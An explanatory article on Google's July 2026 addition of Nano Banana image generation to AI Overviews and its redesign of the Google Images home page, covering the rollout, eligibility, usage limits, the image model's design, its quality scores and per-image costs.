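# AI image generation in Google Search and the 2026 redesign of Google Images

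## What Google announced in July 2026

Google Images, the part of Google Search that finds pictures on the web, opened in July 2001. On 14 July 2026, Google marked the 25th anniversary by announcing two changes to how people find and make pictures in Search. Brad Kellett, a senior engineering director for Search, described both in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026). Most of the press coverage that week drew on his post.

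One of the changes is that users who type a request for a picture will get a newly made one inside an AI Overview, the AI-written answer with links that Google places above ordinary search results for some queries. Google makes the picture with what Kellett calls "our latest Nano Banana model". Nano Banana is Google's family of image models. The feature works only in English and covers every region where AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search interface, could already create images.

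Google also announced a redesign of the Google Images home page, which until then held little more than a search box. The page becomes a gallery of pictures from across the web, which Google updates in real time and tailors to each user's interests. Users can save pictures to collections, Google's named groups of images and links, which then appear as tabs above the gallery. This change has a narrower scope than the first, applying only to desktop users in the United States who search in English and are signed in to a Google account.

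Neither change reached everyone that day. Kellett writes that the gallery "will roll out over the coming weeks", while image generation "will start to roll out" over the same period. The second wording covers only the start of the rollout. PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising, noted that Google gave no completion date for either. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade blog that follows changes to search engines, opened its report by saying that AI Overviews "can now" generate images, but gave the slower schedule a few lines later.

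### Finding a picture and making one

For most of its history, Google Images only retrieved pictures that already existed on the web. Google's software crawls web pages and indexes the pictures on them, along with the surrounding text and whatever it can work out about each picture's content. When someone types a query, the search engine ranks the indexed pictures and shows small copies of the best matches. Each copy links to a page that hosts the picture, so the user can usually see where it came from.

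Unlike image search, an image model creates a new picture from the user's request, so there is no photographer and no host page to visit. It has learned how words and visual patterns go together from a very large number of pictures. The web has plenty of photographs of capybaras, but someone who wants a capybara in a chef's hat cooking breakfast (Google's own example, from 2023) may well find nothing. A generator can fill that gap, but the result is poor evidence about the world because what the model produces may not match a real capybara.

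Image retrieval has long used machine vision, so the use of AI does not distinguish it from image generation. When Google revamped Google Images in July 2010, Fortune (2010) reported the company's claim that the service could tell apart the nine subspecies of leopard, even in an unlabeled picture, by comparing it with similar labeled ones. Such software only finds and identifies pictures that other people took.

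AI Overviews began as a way of summarising text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, describes them as summaries that Google's Gemini models write from indexed web pages and that appear at or near the top of the results, without the user having to open anything. Google said they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*. In AI Mode, the user holds a conversation. Google describes it as a combination of traditional search functions and conversational AI, and the number of queries had more than doubled every quarter since its launch a year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users*. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches.

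All of these are Google's own figures, and none of them shows how many people can ask for a picture, or want to.

### From 2001 to 2026

According to Google, the idea for Google Images came from the green Versace gown Jennifer Lopez wore to the Grammy Awards in 2000. Many people wanted to see the dress, but Google could only offer them text links. Tom's Guide's *Google Search will let you create AI images for free soon* dates the launch of Google Images to 12 July 2001 and gives its initial size as about 250 million images.

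Much of what Google added over the next two decades changed what people could use as a query. Similar Images (2009) let someone who had searched for "bow" click on a hair bow to see more like it instead of archery bows. Search by Image (2011) accepted a picture as the query, either uploaded or pasted in as a web address. Google Lens came to Search in 2018 and let people search with a phone's camera. From 2022 they could combine a photo with typed words, such as a photo of a dining table plus "coffee table". Circle to Search, which arrived on Android phones in 2024, lets users look up something on the screen by drawing around it. In 2025 Google joined Lens to AI Mode, which can split one photo into dozens of smaller searches to cover everything in the scene. All of these features retrieve or describe things that already exist.

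Image generation has a shorter history in Search, which Kellett's list of milestones leaves out. It began in October 2023, when Google added it to the Search Generative Experience (SGE), an experiment that put AI-written answers on the results page. A user typed a request for a picture into the ordinary search box, and SGE returned up to four. Tapping one showed the longer description that the system had written from the request, which the user could edit to get a different picture. In the capybara example, which comes from Google's announcement, *Google; New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search*, the system had added a forest and some bacon to the description.

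Google limited the feature to adults in the United States who searched in English and had opted in to the experiment, and even they were not guaranteed access, according to Tech.co's *How To Use Google's New AI Image Generator in Search*. SGE's answers became AI Overviews in 2024. The arrangement Google announced in July 2026 is therefore very close to one it had tested almost three years before. Users ask for a picture in the normal search box, and it appears in the AI answer above the results.

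In between, Google released a much more popular image model, the first Nano Banana, in August 2025. By 13 October, people had made more than 5 billion images with it, according to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana is coming to Google Search, NotebookLM and Photos* (2025). By 19 May 2026, Google was counting more than 50 billion images for the whole Nano Banana family, according to Neowin's report.

Raisinghani's post also announced the model's arrival in Search. It describes a Create mode in Lens, inside the Google app, that edits a photo the user takes or picks. The same rollout covered AI Mode. BetaNews' *Google slips Nano Banana AI image generator into Search* quotes Google as bringing Nano Banana to Search "via Google Lens and AI Mode", and TechRadar's *Google just dropped its Nano Banana AI image generator into your search* reported that users could make images from scratch in AI Mode.

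Google Search could therefore already generate images from text about nine months before the anniversary. The July announcement moved that ability to a more prominent place. Google offered the feature only in regions where AI Mode already created images, so it did not bring image generation to any new country. But more people were likely to come across it, because AI Overviews have about two and a half times as many monthly users as AI Mode, and those users can create images without leaving the page.

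The move also fits a wider plan to bring the two products together. Eight days after the anniversary post, Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that people were adopting "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode". If Google is combining the two, a feature of one was likely to appear in the other.

The gallery also has a forerunner in the Images tab that Google added to its phone app in November 2025. *We're introducing a new way to explore and organize images* (Collada, 2025) describes the tab as showing new pictures each day, tailored to the user's interests, which users can save to collections. The July home page brings much the same idea to the desktop.

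### The headlines and Google's wording

Some of the coverage went further than the post did. HotHardware's *Google Images Gets Biggest Redesign In 25 Years With New AI Tools* has the most sweeping headline, but Kellett makes no such claim about Google Images. HotHardware does mention that Google described the search box it introduced earlier in 2026 as the biggest upgrade to that box in over 25 years, and the headline may echo that description.

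Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Engadget's *Google Images is getting a makeover for its 25th anniversary* says the interface "doesn't look much different from its current design". Gizmodo's *Google Images Is Trying to Be… Pinterest?* says the home page had stayed mostly white, with a search bar in the middle, through all the earlier changes, and would now show signed-in users a stream of pictures before they typed anything. Ars Technica's *Google revamps image search for its 25th anniversary with more images* (2026) also describes the old page as having a plain search bar. Search Engine Roundtable showed the two versions one after the other and pointed out that the search bar moves to the top but keeps all its old features.

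Gizmodo is right that the change to the home page is large. Engadget's remark makes more sense as a comment on the pages a user reaches after searching or saving, since its article goes on to discuss an "Image results page" and the tabs on the page of saved items. Whether the 2026 redesign is the "biggest" depends partly on those pages, which Google has redesigned before for a much wider public. Fortune reported that the 2010 version had gone to 10% of users and would reach everybody by the end of that week. Digital Trends' *Redesigned Google Images enhances search experience with new layout and increased speed* covered a different redesign, which put the results into a panel within the page and let people browse them with the keyboard. The 2026 redesign may well be the biggest change to the look of the front page, but it probably isn't the biggest by the number of people who would notice,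 at least while it remains limited to signed-in desktop users in one country.

The word "free" also comes from the press. It appears in the Tom's Guide headline but not in Kellett's post, which mentions neither a price nor a limit on how many images a user can make. A feature of ordinary Google searches is probably free to use, but that doesn't mean its use is unlimited.

The claim about personal tailoring has also changed in news coverage. Kellett applies it to the gallery on the home page, which users see before searching. Engadget applies it to "the results you'll see in the new version", which suggests that two people who search for the same thing will get different pictures. Google might rank image results by personal interest, but the anniversary post gives no evidence that it will.

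Kellett's post doesn't specify which Nano Banana model he means by "latest". HotHardware, Tom's Guide and Li's *Google Images marks 25 years with personalized homepage redesign* all identify it as Nano Banana 2 Lite, a fast and cheap version from late June 2026, and this may be correct.

### Timeline, July to November 2026

The events below run from the announcement to late November.

- 14 July: Google announces image generation in AI Overviews and the new Google Images home page.
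- 22 July: Pichai describes AI Overviews and AI Mode to investors as a single search experience.
- 14 August: Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) shows AI-drawn cooking steps in an AI Overview for a recipe search that had not asked for a picture.
- 17 August: Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google, says that the recipe test has ended and was not the July feature, as Schwartz reports in *Google Search pauses AI-generated images within AI Overviews*.
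- 19 August: Custom visual layouts and interactive tools, which Google's AI builds for a particular query, start to reach AI Overviews, having launched in AI Mode the year before, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*.
- 6 October: Google releases a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, and it works in AI Mode the same day, as Schwartz notes in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* (2026).
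- 13 November: Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back*, gets AI Overviews to generate pictures in some browsers and meets a refusal in others.
- 19 November: A Lens button in image results now leads to a follow-up question in an AI Overview or AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode*.
- 27 November: Search Engine Roundtable reports that AI Mode accepts several image uploads at once and has a button for follow-up questions on its image results.

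## How a search request becomes a generated picture

Suppose someone in Chicago types "draw a capybara cooking breakfast" into the ordinary Google search box. If the July feature works for that person, an AI Overview containing a newly generated picture appears above the results. Google has described the request and the picture, and reporters have seen both. Google has said much less publicly about what its software does in between, so parts of the process described below are inferences, mostly from how Google's other features work.

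### From the query to the picture

The process starts with a normal search. Kellett calls the input "a simple text prompt", and Tom's Guide explained before the rollout that users would type it in the search bar without opening a separate tool. Schwartz got a picture from an AI Overview in November, so the evidence for this step includes a reporter's test as well as Google's own account.

Google's software then decides whether to show an AI Overview, since only some searches get one. Google writes in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that overviews appear when its systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful", for example to someone who wants a quick understanding of information from several sources. Robby Stein, a Google vice president, told CNN that Google tries overviews on particular kinds of question and drops them where people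 don't engage, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*.

A request for a drawing doesn't fit the help page's example very well, because the user isn't trying to understand anything. Presumably Google's software treats the request itself as a good enough reason to show an overview, because an AI Overview appeared even in the browsers where Schwartz couldn't get a picture. The overview there read "I cannot generate images directly."

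Next, the software has to recognise that the user wants a new picture. Google has stated its rule for this, covered in the next part of this section, but not the method. The most likely method is tool calling, in which a language model produces a structured instruction that other software carries out. The Gemini model that writes the overview would read "draw a capybara cooking breakfast" and send an instruction to an image generator instead of writing about capybaras. Google does use tool calling in Search, but it might instead sort queries with a smaller program before Gemini reads them. The user would see the same thing either way.

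Google also has to check at some point whether the user is eligible. Kellett's post gives two conditions, the English language and a supported region. Google may also check age, sign-in and the number of pictures already made, but this is inferred from AI Mode, where it applies such limits. Running all these checks before calling the image model would make sense, since each picture costs Google money to make, but the company hasn't published the order.

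The Nano Banana model then generates a picture from a description. Google says the model makes the picture "completely from scratch", so the result shouldn't be a retouched photo from a website. Whether the model receives the user's exact words is unknown. In the 2023 experiment, Google's system first expanded the request into a longer description, and AI Overviews may well do something similar.

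The finished picture appears inside the AI Overview, as Google announced and Schwartz's screenshots show. Kellett's wording suggests that each request produces one picture, whereas the 2023 experiment returned up to four. Google also seems to make a new picture each time instead of storing one for each query. Derek Hobson, who first spotted the November pictures, had posted a drawing of a man named Wil Reynolds on LinkedIn, and Schwartz got a different drawing when he tried the query.

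A user who then wants to change the picture, for example by adding a chef's hat, should be able to do so in AI Mode, which can edit pictures from a typed description. An April 2026 version of Google's help page explains how to get there from an AI Overview on a phone. The user selects "Show more" and types into a bar marked "Ask anything", which opens AI Mode and keeps the context of the original search. By 24 November, Google was advertising the same step on its main page about Search without limiting it to phones.

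But no source shows anyone doing this with a picture from an AI Overview. Google promises that the context carries over, but that could mean only the words of the search, not the picture. In that case AI Mode would have to generate a second capybara, which might look quite different from the first.

### When a search counts as a request

The clearest statement of the trigger rule came from Stein about a month after the announcement, when the recipe site Inspired Taste complained on X about AI-drawn cooking steps in an AI Overview. Stein contrasted that test with the July feature, "which only triggers when users explicitly ask to generate an image", Schwartz reported.

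The word "only" in Stein's rule means that a picture requires an explicit request, but even a clear request can fail because of the user's country, the state of the rollout, or what they want drawn. The rule also covers just the July feature. It doesn't rule out unrequested AI pictures in AI Overviews, which the experiment he was commenting on had produced.

Three searches show where the rule is clear and where it isn't.

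"Draw a capybara" is the easy case because it is an explicit instruction to make something, and the July feature should respond if it is available. But some people who type it want to learn how to draw one, and Google hasn't explained how its software tells these users apart.

A search for "picture of a capybara" mentions a picture but doesn't ask Google to create one, and the web has plenty of capybara photos. On the natural reading of Stein's rule, Google should return existing pictures. The rule is harder to apply when the same phrasing describes something that doesn't exist. "Picture of a capybara in a chef's hat cooking breakfast" contains no verb such as "draw" or "create", yet a new picture may be the only way to satisfy it. Stein's word "explicitly" suggests that this search shouldn't trigger image generation either, but Google has published no list of qualifying words and no examples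 of borderline requests.

Kellett's explanation of the feature differs slightly from Stein's rule. He presents image generation as a help for people with a specific vision "where an image doesn't yet exist". If Google followed that idea strictly, "draw a capybara" wouldn't need a generated picture, because artists have already put many drawings of capybaras online. Stein's rule depends on the wording of the request, regardless of which pictures already exist. Tom's Guide prepared ten prompts for trying out the feature, all beginning with "Create a". One asks for "the ultimate breakfast sandwich", which would still count as a request under Stein's rule even though there are already many photographs of breakfast sandwiches.

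Someone who searches for "how to cook squash" wants instructions, so the July feature should stay off. The August experiment, however, had put AI-drawn steps on a search for a spaghetti squash recipe, as Search Engine Roundtable showed. This led people to confuse the two, since both show an AI picture in an AI Overview, although they differ in what the user typed.

### Who can use it

Google hasn't published a separate list of countries for image generation in AI Overviews. Kellett's post instead refers readers to the regions where AI Mode can create images, which Google lists on its help page *Create and edit images in AI Mode*. In June 2026 the page listed 157 countries and territories, including the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and Antarctica. It omitted every European country, including all EU states, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Google gave no reason on the page.

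AI Overviews are more widely available. Google's April list for them includes the UK, Switzerland and nearly every EU state. A user in London can therefore get an AI Overview about capybaras but, if the June list still holds, shouldn't get a generated picture of a capybara.

Windows Report's *Google Search Adds Image Creation Through AI Mode on Desktop* describes a test in which the reporter asked three other people to look for the image option in AI Mode. Both users in India could create images, but the user in Serbia could open AI Mode and found no such option. India is on Google's list and Serbia isn't. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that Google enforces the list by hiding the option.

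Access also depends on language. AI Mode can create images in 18 languages, including Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, but Google announced the AI Overview version in English only. Someone searching in Portuguese would have to open AI Mode to generate a picture.

In AI Mode, only people aged 18 or over can create images. The number they can make in any 24-hour period depends on whether they pay for one of Google's AI plans:

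| Plan | Images per 24 hours |
|---|---|
| No plan | 20 |
| Google AI Plus | 50 |
| Google AI Pro | 100 |
| Google AI Ultra | 1,000 |

Google warns that these limits may change with demand and available capacity. People who run out can wait or upgrade. Nano Banana Pro, which Google recommends for infographics and diagrams, has separate daily limits in AI Mode. Adults in the United States can use it in English, but users in the other listed locations need a Pro or Ultra plan.

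Google has not stated whether any of these limits apply to AI Overviews. A user who has made 20 pictures in AI Mode might be unable to make more through ordinary searches, or might have a separate allowance there. Google offers AI Overviews "to all users" in the places it lists, and people can search without signing in. But Google would probably need people to sign in to enforce an adults-only rule or count their pictures reliably. According to Windows Report, it requires this in AI Mode, so a similar requirement in AI Overviews is likely but unconfirmed.

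Google describes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off, but after searching, a user can choose the "Web" filter to see only text-based links.

### Other ways to ask for a picture

To create a picture in AI Mode on a computer, the user clicks the plus icon in the "Ask anything" bar, selects "Create images" and types a description. Because the user has already chosen the image tool, Google's software doesn't have to work out whether "picture of a capybara" means an existing picture or a new one. The user can also upload a photo and describe how to change it, whereas Google announced the AI Overview feature only for pictures made from text.

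Windows Report found that users could open this tool from a shortcut in the address bar of Google's Chrome browser or from the AI Mode button on the Google home page, which also worked in other browsers. Of the two users in India, the one on a Mac had no shortcut in Chrome but could still create pictures through the home page.

Google has also been moving image creation closer to the search box. In May 2026 it announced a row of shortcuts under the redesigned box, including one called "Create" that opens Nano Banana in Google Lens, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more*. Schwartz reported that by October the Google app had a banana icon below the box, which Stein told people to tap to start creating.

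Google tested a similar change on its web home page. In August, it confirmed a limited test of three buttons under the search box, labelled "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm", according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page*. On the Chinese technology site IT168, 钟 (2026), in *谷歌正在测试AI优先首页*, reported that a small group of signed-out users saw the new page, which dropped the traditional search button but kept "I'm Feeling Lucky". These users could ask about files or brainstorm, but they had to sign in to create an image. 钟 suggests that Google wanted to confirm who people were before using computing power on pictures. This is a guess, though it fits with the daily limits in AI Mode.

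By 20 November, Google had moved beyond testing and begun rolling out a new desktop home page worldwide, with three Gemini-powered buttons in place of "Google Search" (Mehta, 2026, *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button*). These are probably the three buttons from August. The page also has a sidebar that lists the user's recent AI searches.

These buttons are separate from the July feature, although both let people make pictures from Google's front page. A user who clicks "Create images" chooses the tool before typing, whereas the July feature has to respond to an ordinary search. The spread of the buttons therefore doesn't show that everyone can generate images in AI Overviews.

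### What testers found in November

On 13 November, four months after Google's announcement, Schwartz got pictures from AI Overviews in some browsers but not others. He described this as the return of a feature that Google had paused in August.

That account is probably wrong. Google ended the recipe experiment in August, and Stein carefully distinguished it from the July feature, a distinction Schwartz quotes in his November report. Schwartz and Hobson had asked for the pictures they got, which matches the July feature, and neither Stein's statement nor Schwartz's report shows that Google ever withdrew that feature. The November pictures may have appeared because a slow rollout was reaching more people.

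A gradual rollout would also explain the difference between browsers. Companies often turn on a new feature for a random share of users or browsers and then increase that share, so one person can have the feature in one browser but not in another. Sign-in is another possible explanation. If AI Overviews follow AI Mode's rules, Schwartz would get a picture only in a browser where he was signed in to an adult account. He doesn't mention whether he was signed in. Repeating the request in a single browser, first signed in and then signed out, would test this.

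Schwartz wondered about a third cause. The day before his test, Google had switched Search to a new language model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and he thought the two were "probably" related. Google's description of the upgrade partly supports this. *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the company's list of improvements, which includes a better understanding of what users want, better tool calling and "more images" in responses. A model with those strengths should be better at recognizing a request for a picture and passing it to an image generator.

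The case against a connection is somewhat stronger. Google's list doesn't mention image generation, and "more images" could easily mean more pictures found on the web. Hydrogen also became available to all Search users worldwide at once, so it can't by itself explain why one browser produced a picture and another didn't. Hydrogen became the default model in AI Mode, but Stein wrote that AI Overviews use it for the "hardest questions", and "Draw a capybara" is unlikely to be one. Hydrogen may have helped in some way, but so far the only evidence is that the two events happened a day apart.

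As of 24 November, Google's Search page still did not list image generation in AI Overviews among its latest innovations, although it promoted Hydrogen and custom interactive visuals. A promotional page needn't mention every feature, so the omission is only weak evidence about the rollout. The most recent direct test is still Schwartz's from 13 November, which had mixed results.

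## The image model behind the feature

Kellett very probably meant Nano Banana 2 Lite when he wrote "our latest Nano Banana model". Google had released Lite on 30 June 2026, two weeks before his post, and didn't release another new Nano Banana model until October. Li, one of the reporters who identified the model as Lite in July, gives no source, so he may have heard it from Google or inferred it from the word "latest".

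Google was already putting the model into Search by then. Its launch post, *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, lists AI Mode among the products that would start getting Lite on the model's release day. The post doesn't mention AI Overviews, where Google hadn't yet announced image generation.

The main alternative is Nano Banana 2, a slower and more expensive model from February 2026. It became the default in AI Mode and Google Lens that month, according to Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model*. Google might have used "latest" loosely to mean the whole second generation. But Lite is a better fit for a results page, where people expect an answer almost immediately and Google may have to pay to generate a very large number of images.

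It's harder to tell whether AI Overviews still use Lite. Nano Banana 2.1, which Google described as better than all its earlier image models, reached AI Mode on 6 October. Schwartz wrote at the time that he didn't think AI Overviews used it yet, but he gave no evidence.

He could easily be right, because Google doesn't move all its products to a new model at once. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google Pics, an app for making and editing images, only began switching to 2.1 on 16 November. That was almost six weeks after AI Mode. AI Overviews may have had a similar delay, or Google may have switched them without an announcement. The drawings Schwartz and Hobson got in November don't settle the matter, because a drawing alone doesn't show which Nano Banana model made it. Lite remains the best-supported answer, but 2.1 has been a real possibility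 since October.

### The Nano Banana family

"Nano Banana" began as a placeholder codename for the first model, and Google kept it after the model became popular. The table lists the four models that existed when Google announced the July feature and the use Google suggests for each.

| Model | Formal name | Released | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | None; Google tells developers to move to 2 Lite |
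| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Complex professional work where accuracy matters more than speed |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | General use |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Fast work in large volumes |

Google built Lite on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap text model, and Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, even though Nano Banana 2's formal name includes "3.1". The two may therefore differ in more than size, although their names imply that Lite is just a smaller version.

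### From prompt to pixels

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. It writes by predicting one token after another. A Gemini image model extends this to pictures by reading the request as tokens and producing image tokens, which carry visual information. Another piece of software, usually called a decoder, then turns those tokens into colored pixels.

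Lite uses 1,120 image tokens for each picture, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite)*. A square picture at the model's only resolution is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each token accounts for about 936 pixels on average, roughly the area of a square 31 pixels wide.

Google hasn't said that each token in Lite describes one tile of the picture, and the figures for Nano Banana 2, which can draw at several sizes, are evidence against it. Google's price list for developers gives 747 tokens for a picture 512 pixels wide, 1,120 for one 1,024 pixels wide, 1,680 for 2,048 pixels and 2,520 for 4,096. Each step quadruples the number of pixels but raises the number of tokens by only half. If each token described a tile of fixed size, the number of tokens would quadruple too.

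One possible explanation is that the decoder adds much of the fine detail when it makes a large picture, so the tokens only have to describe the broad arrangement. Another is that the token counts are partly a billing convention that doesn't match what happens inside the model.

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Nano Banana 2 as a "mixture-of-experts transformer" with an undisclosed rendering model, or decoder. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and "mixture of experts" means that only some parts of the network run for each token, which saves computing power. In other image generators, the decoder is sometimes a network that translates the tokens directly into pixels, and sometimes a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and cleans it up in steps until a picture appears. Lite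 could use either, since Google hasn't published enough about the decoder to tell.

Google also has not disclosed details of the training data or the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network whose count is a rough measure of its size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the model card that serves as the company's main technical document on Lite, only refers readers to the underlying text model's card for architecture and training data. According to the Lite card, Google trained the model on its own TPU chips.

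Developers can set Lite's thinking level to minimal or high. Thinking means producing extra text tokens to work through the request before drawing. For the capybara cooking breakfast, those tokens might specify where the stove goes and which paw holds the pan. Google hasn't published which setting AI Overviews use.

### Size and speed

Lite makes pictures of about one megapixel and nothing larger. That is enough for a picture inside an AI Overview, but a square one printed at 300 dots per inch, a common standard for photographs, would be less than nine centimeters wide. Developers can pick from 14 shapes, including a square, a 16:9 widescreen and a strip eight times as long as it is wide.

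Google has given two different figures for speed. In the launch post, it promises a picture from text in four seconds. On the developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite image*, it describes the model as "targeting a sub-2 second latency" and then lists that speed among the model's key capabilities.

Max Child, a customer who runs Weekend, the maker of a voice-controlled TV game, told Google DeepMind that Lite was about 2.7 times faster than Nano Banana 2 at the same picture size. DeepLearning.AI gives four to six seconds for a picture from Nano Banana 2, which would put Lite at about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds. This estimate is rough because the two sources probably measured under different conditions, and Child's praise appears on Google's own product page. Still, it suggests that the two-second target is achievable at least some of the time. Thinking and heavy traffic could both push the time up towards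 four seconds.

A Search user would probably wait longer than the model takes to generate an image, because the other steps between the query and the picture also take time.

### What the Elo scores mean

To compare the quality of image models, Google showed people pairs of pictures side by side and asked for their preference. It then turned the results into Elo scores. The method comes from chess, where a player's rating goes up after beating strong opponents and down after losing to weak ones. A single score means nothing on its own. The gap between two scores gives the expected win rate:

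expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − own score) / 400))

The model card scores Lite at 1059 for general text-to-image requests when it uses thinking, and Nano Banana 2 at 1080. Under the Elo formula, this 21-point gap means people should prefer Lite's picture in about 47 of every 100 comparisons with Nano Banana 2, if a tie counts as half a win (1 / (1 + 10^(21/400)) ≈ 0.47).

The rest of this table is calculated the same way. Google doesn't state its exact formula, so the win rates are based on the assumption that it uses the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

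| Opponent | Opponent's score | Lite's lead | Lite's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, low setting | 1122 | −63 | 41% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1080 | −21 | 47% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1018 | +41 | 56% |
| Original Nano Banana | 929 | +130 | 68% |

Lite is clearly better than the model it replaces and only slightly worse than Nano Banana 2. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points. If the errors are independent, Lite trails Nano Banana 2 by about 12 to 30 points, which means it would win 46% to 48% of comparisons between the two. The difference is probably real, but few people would notice it from a handful of pictures.

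TechRadar's *I tried Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google's new 4-second AI image generator* describes an informal trial with a similar result. The reviewer asked both models for a steampunk fleet sailing through space and showed people the images without labels. More than one person guessed wrong or suspected that a single model had made both. The reviewer still thought careful study would reveal the better one.

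Thinking makes little difference on these general requests. Lite scores 1055 without it, which is within the margin of error of its score with thinking. Thinking helps a little more with visual design (1047 with it, 1027 without), but Lite scored higher without it on social media trends. If Google has turned thinking off in AI Overviews to save time, most users asking for a capybara wouldn't lose much.

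Lite falls further behind at editing existing pictures. It scores 983 for general editing against 1062 for Nano Banana 2, which gives Lite an expected win rate of 39%. For changing text within a picture, the rate drops to 30%. Google announced image generation in AI Overviews only for making pictures from text, so the gap matters less there than it would for someone who goes on to AI Mode to add a chef's hat to a picture.

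All these scores come from Google, which chose the test requests and ran the comparisons. Arena.ai provides an outside check through public rankings based on votes between pictures from different models. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported Arena.ai's text-to-image results after Lite's release. Lite was fifth with 1,250 points, Nano Banana Pro had 1,245, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led with 1,386.

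Arena's scale and Google's have different starting points, so only the gaps within each ranking can be compared. Arena's scores are all higher, but that doesn't mean its voters liked Lite more. Lite trails GPT-Image-2 by 136 points on Arena, which gives it an expected win rate of 31%, well below the 41% from Google's card.

The most likely reason is that Google's card lists the OpenAI model at its low setting, which is probably a faster, cheaper mode that produces worse pictures. That is a reasonable comparison for a model as cheap as Lite, but a reader who misses the word "low" in the entry's name would underestimate OpenAI's lead. Different requests and different voters could also account for part of the gap.

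The two rankings agree more closely on Google's own models. Arena rates Lite and Nano Banana Pro practically level (Lite's expected win rate is 51%), and Google rates Lite somewhat higher. In both rankings, Lite matches or beats a model that costs about four times as much, at least on general requests.

The Arena ranking dates from summer 2026, before Nano Banana 2.1 came out. Lite may well have dropped below fifth place since then.

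Both rankings measure which pictures people prefer, so a picture can score well even if it contains errors. The programmer Simon Willison tried Lite on the day it came out, asking for a crowded "Where's Waldo" scene with a raccoon holding a ham radio. He preferred the result to those he had got from the other Nano Banana models in April (Willison, 2026, *Nano Banana 2 Lite*). It showed a woodland festival with two misspelled banners, "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and "FOREST FIVAL", but he might well have chosen it in a side-by-side vote despite those mistakes.

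Google's card lists text rendering in several languages among the things Google tested and mentions an automatic test of factual accuracy, but it gives no separate score for either. Someone asking for a labeled diagram would most want to see those scores.

### What a picture costs

Google doesn't charge people for pictures in ordinary searches, but it charges developers who use Lite in their own products $30 per million image tokens. Each picture uses 1,120 tokens, so it costs 3.36 cents, which Google rounds to 3.4 in its launch post. Nano Banana 2 uses the same number of tokens for a picture of the same size but costs twice as much per token, so each picture costs 6.7 cents.

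The request itself adds almost nothing to the price of a picture. Developers pay 25 cents per million input tokens, and a typical request is a few dozen tokens at most. Thinking tokens cost more, at $1.50 per million, but a thousand of them would add only 0.15 cents.

AI Mode lets a user without a paid plan make up to 20 pictures a day. Twenty pictures would cost about 67 cents at Lite's list price, compared with about $1.34 for Nano Banana 2.

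Most people will make far fewer pictures, but AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users. If 1% of them each made one picture in a month, the resulting 25 million pictures would cost about $840,000 at list price with Lite and twice that with Nano Banana 2. The 1% is only an illustration, since Google hasn't published how many people use the feature.

These prices are not Google's own costs, since a list price normally includes a profit and the expense of billing and supporting outside customers. Google charges developers less, 1.68 cents for the same picture, if they submit requests in batches and wait for the results. Unless Google loses money on those orders, a picture from Lite costs it less than 1.68 cents to make, at least when it has spare computing capacity. Google says Lite needs much less computing on its TPU chips but gives no figures.

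Other expenses raise the total cost of a picture in Search. Google also has to run the text model that writes the overview, and probably software that checks the request and the finished picture. If its chips are fully booked, each free picture also takes up chip time that Google could have sold. The list price is still a sensible upper estimate of the cost of generating the picture itself.

Google may soon have less financial reason to keep Lite in AI Overviews. Loupia (2026), in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, reports that developers pay half as much per image with 2.1. If this means half the price of Nano Banana 2, then 2.1 costs about the same as Lite. Google might still keep Lite for its speed, since it designed the model mainly to be fast.

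### Diagrams and recent events

Small mistakes hardly matter in a fanciful picture like the capybara, but they matter much more when someone wants to learn from the picture, as people using a search engine often do.

The Google DeepMind card lists several weaknesses that could spoil the result if a student typed "create a labeled diagram of the human heart". Lite renders small text poorly, often blurring it, and a heart diagram needs a dozen or so small labels. It sometimes confuses left and right, which is a particular problem here because anatomy books draw the heart as if the patient were facing the reader, with the left ventricle on the right side of the page. The card also describes the model as limited in factual accuracy and three-dimensional reasoning, so even a sharp label could point to the wrong blood vessel.

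Someone who already knows anatomy would spot such mistakes, but the student who asked for the diagram probably wouldn't. Google DeepMind warns on its product page that the model may get facts wrong in infographics and annotated diagrams, and tells users to check them. Some AI Mode users can use Nano Banana Pro for this kind of work, but as far as Google has described AI Overviews, they don't let users choose a model.

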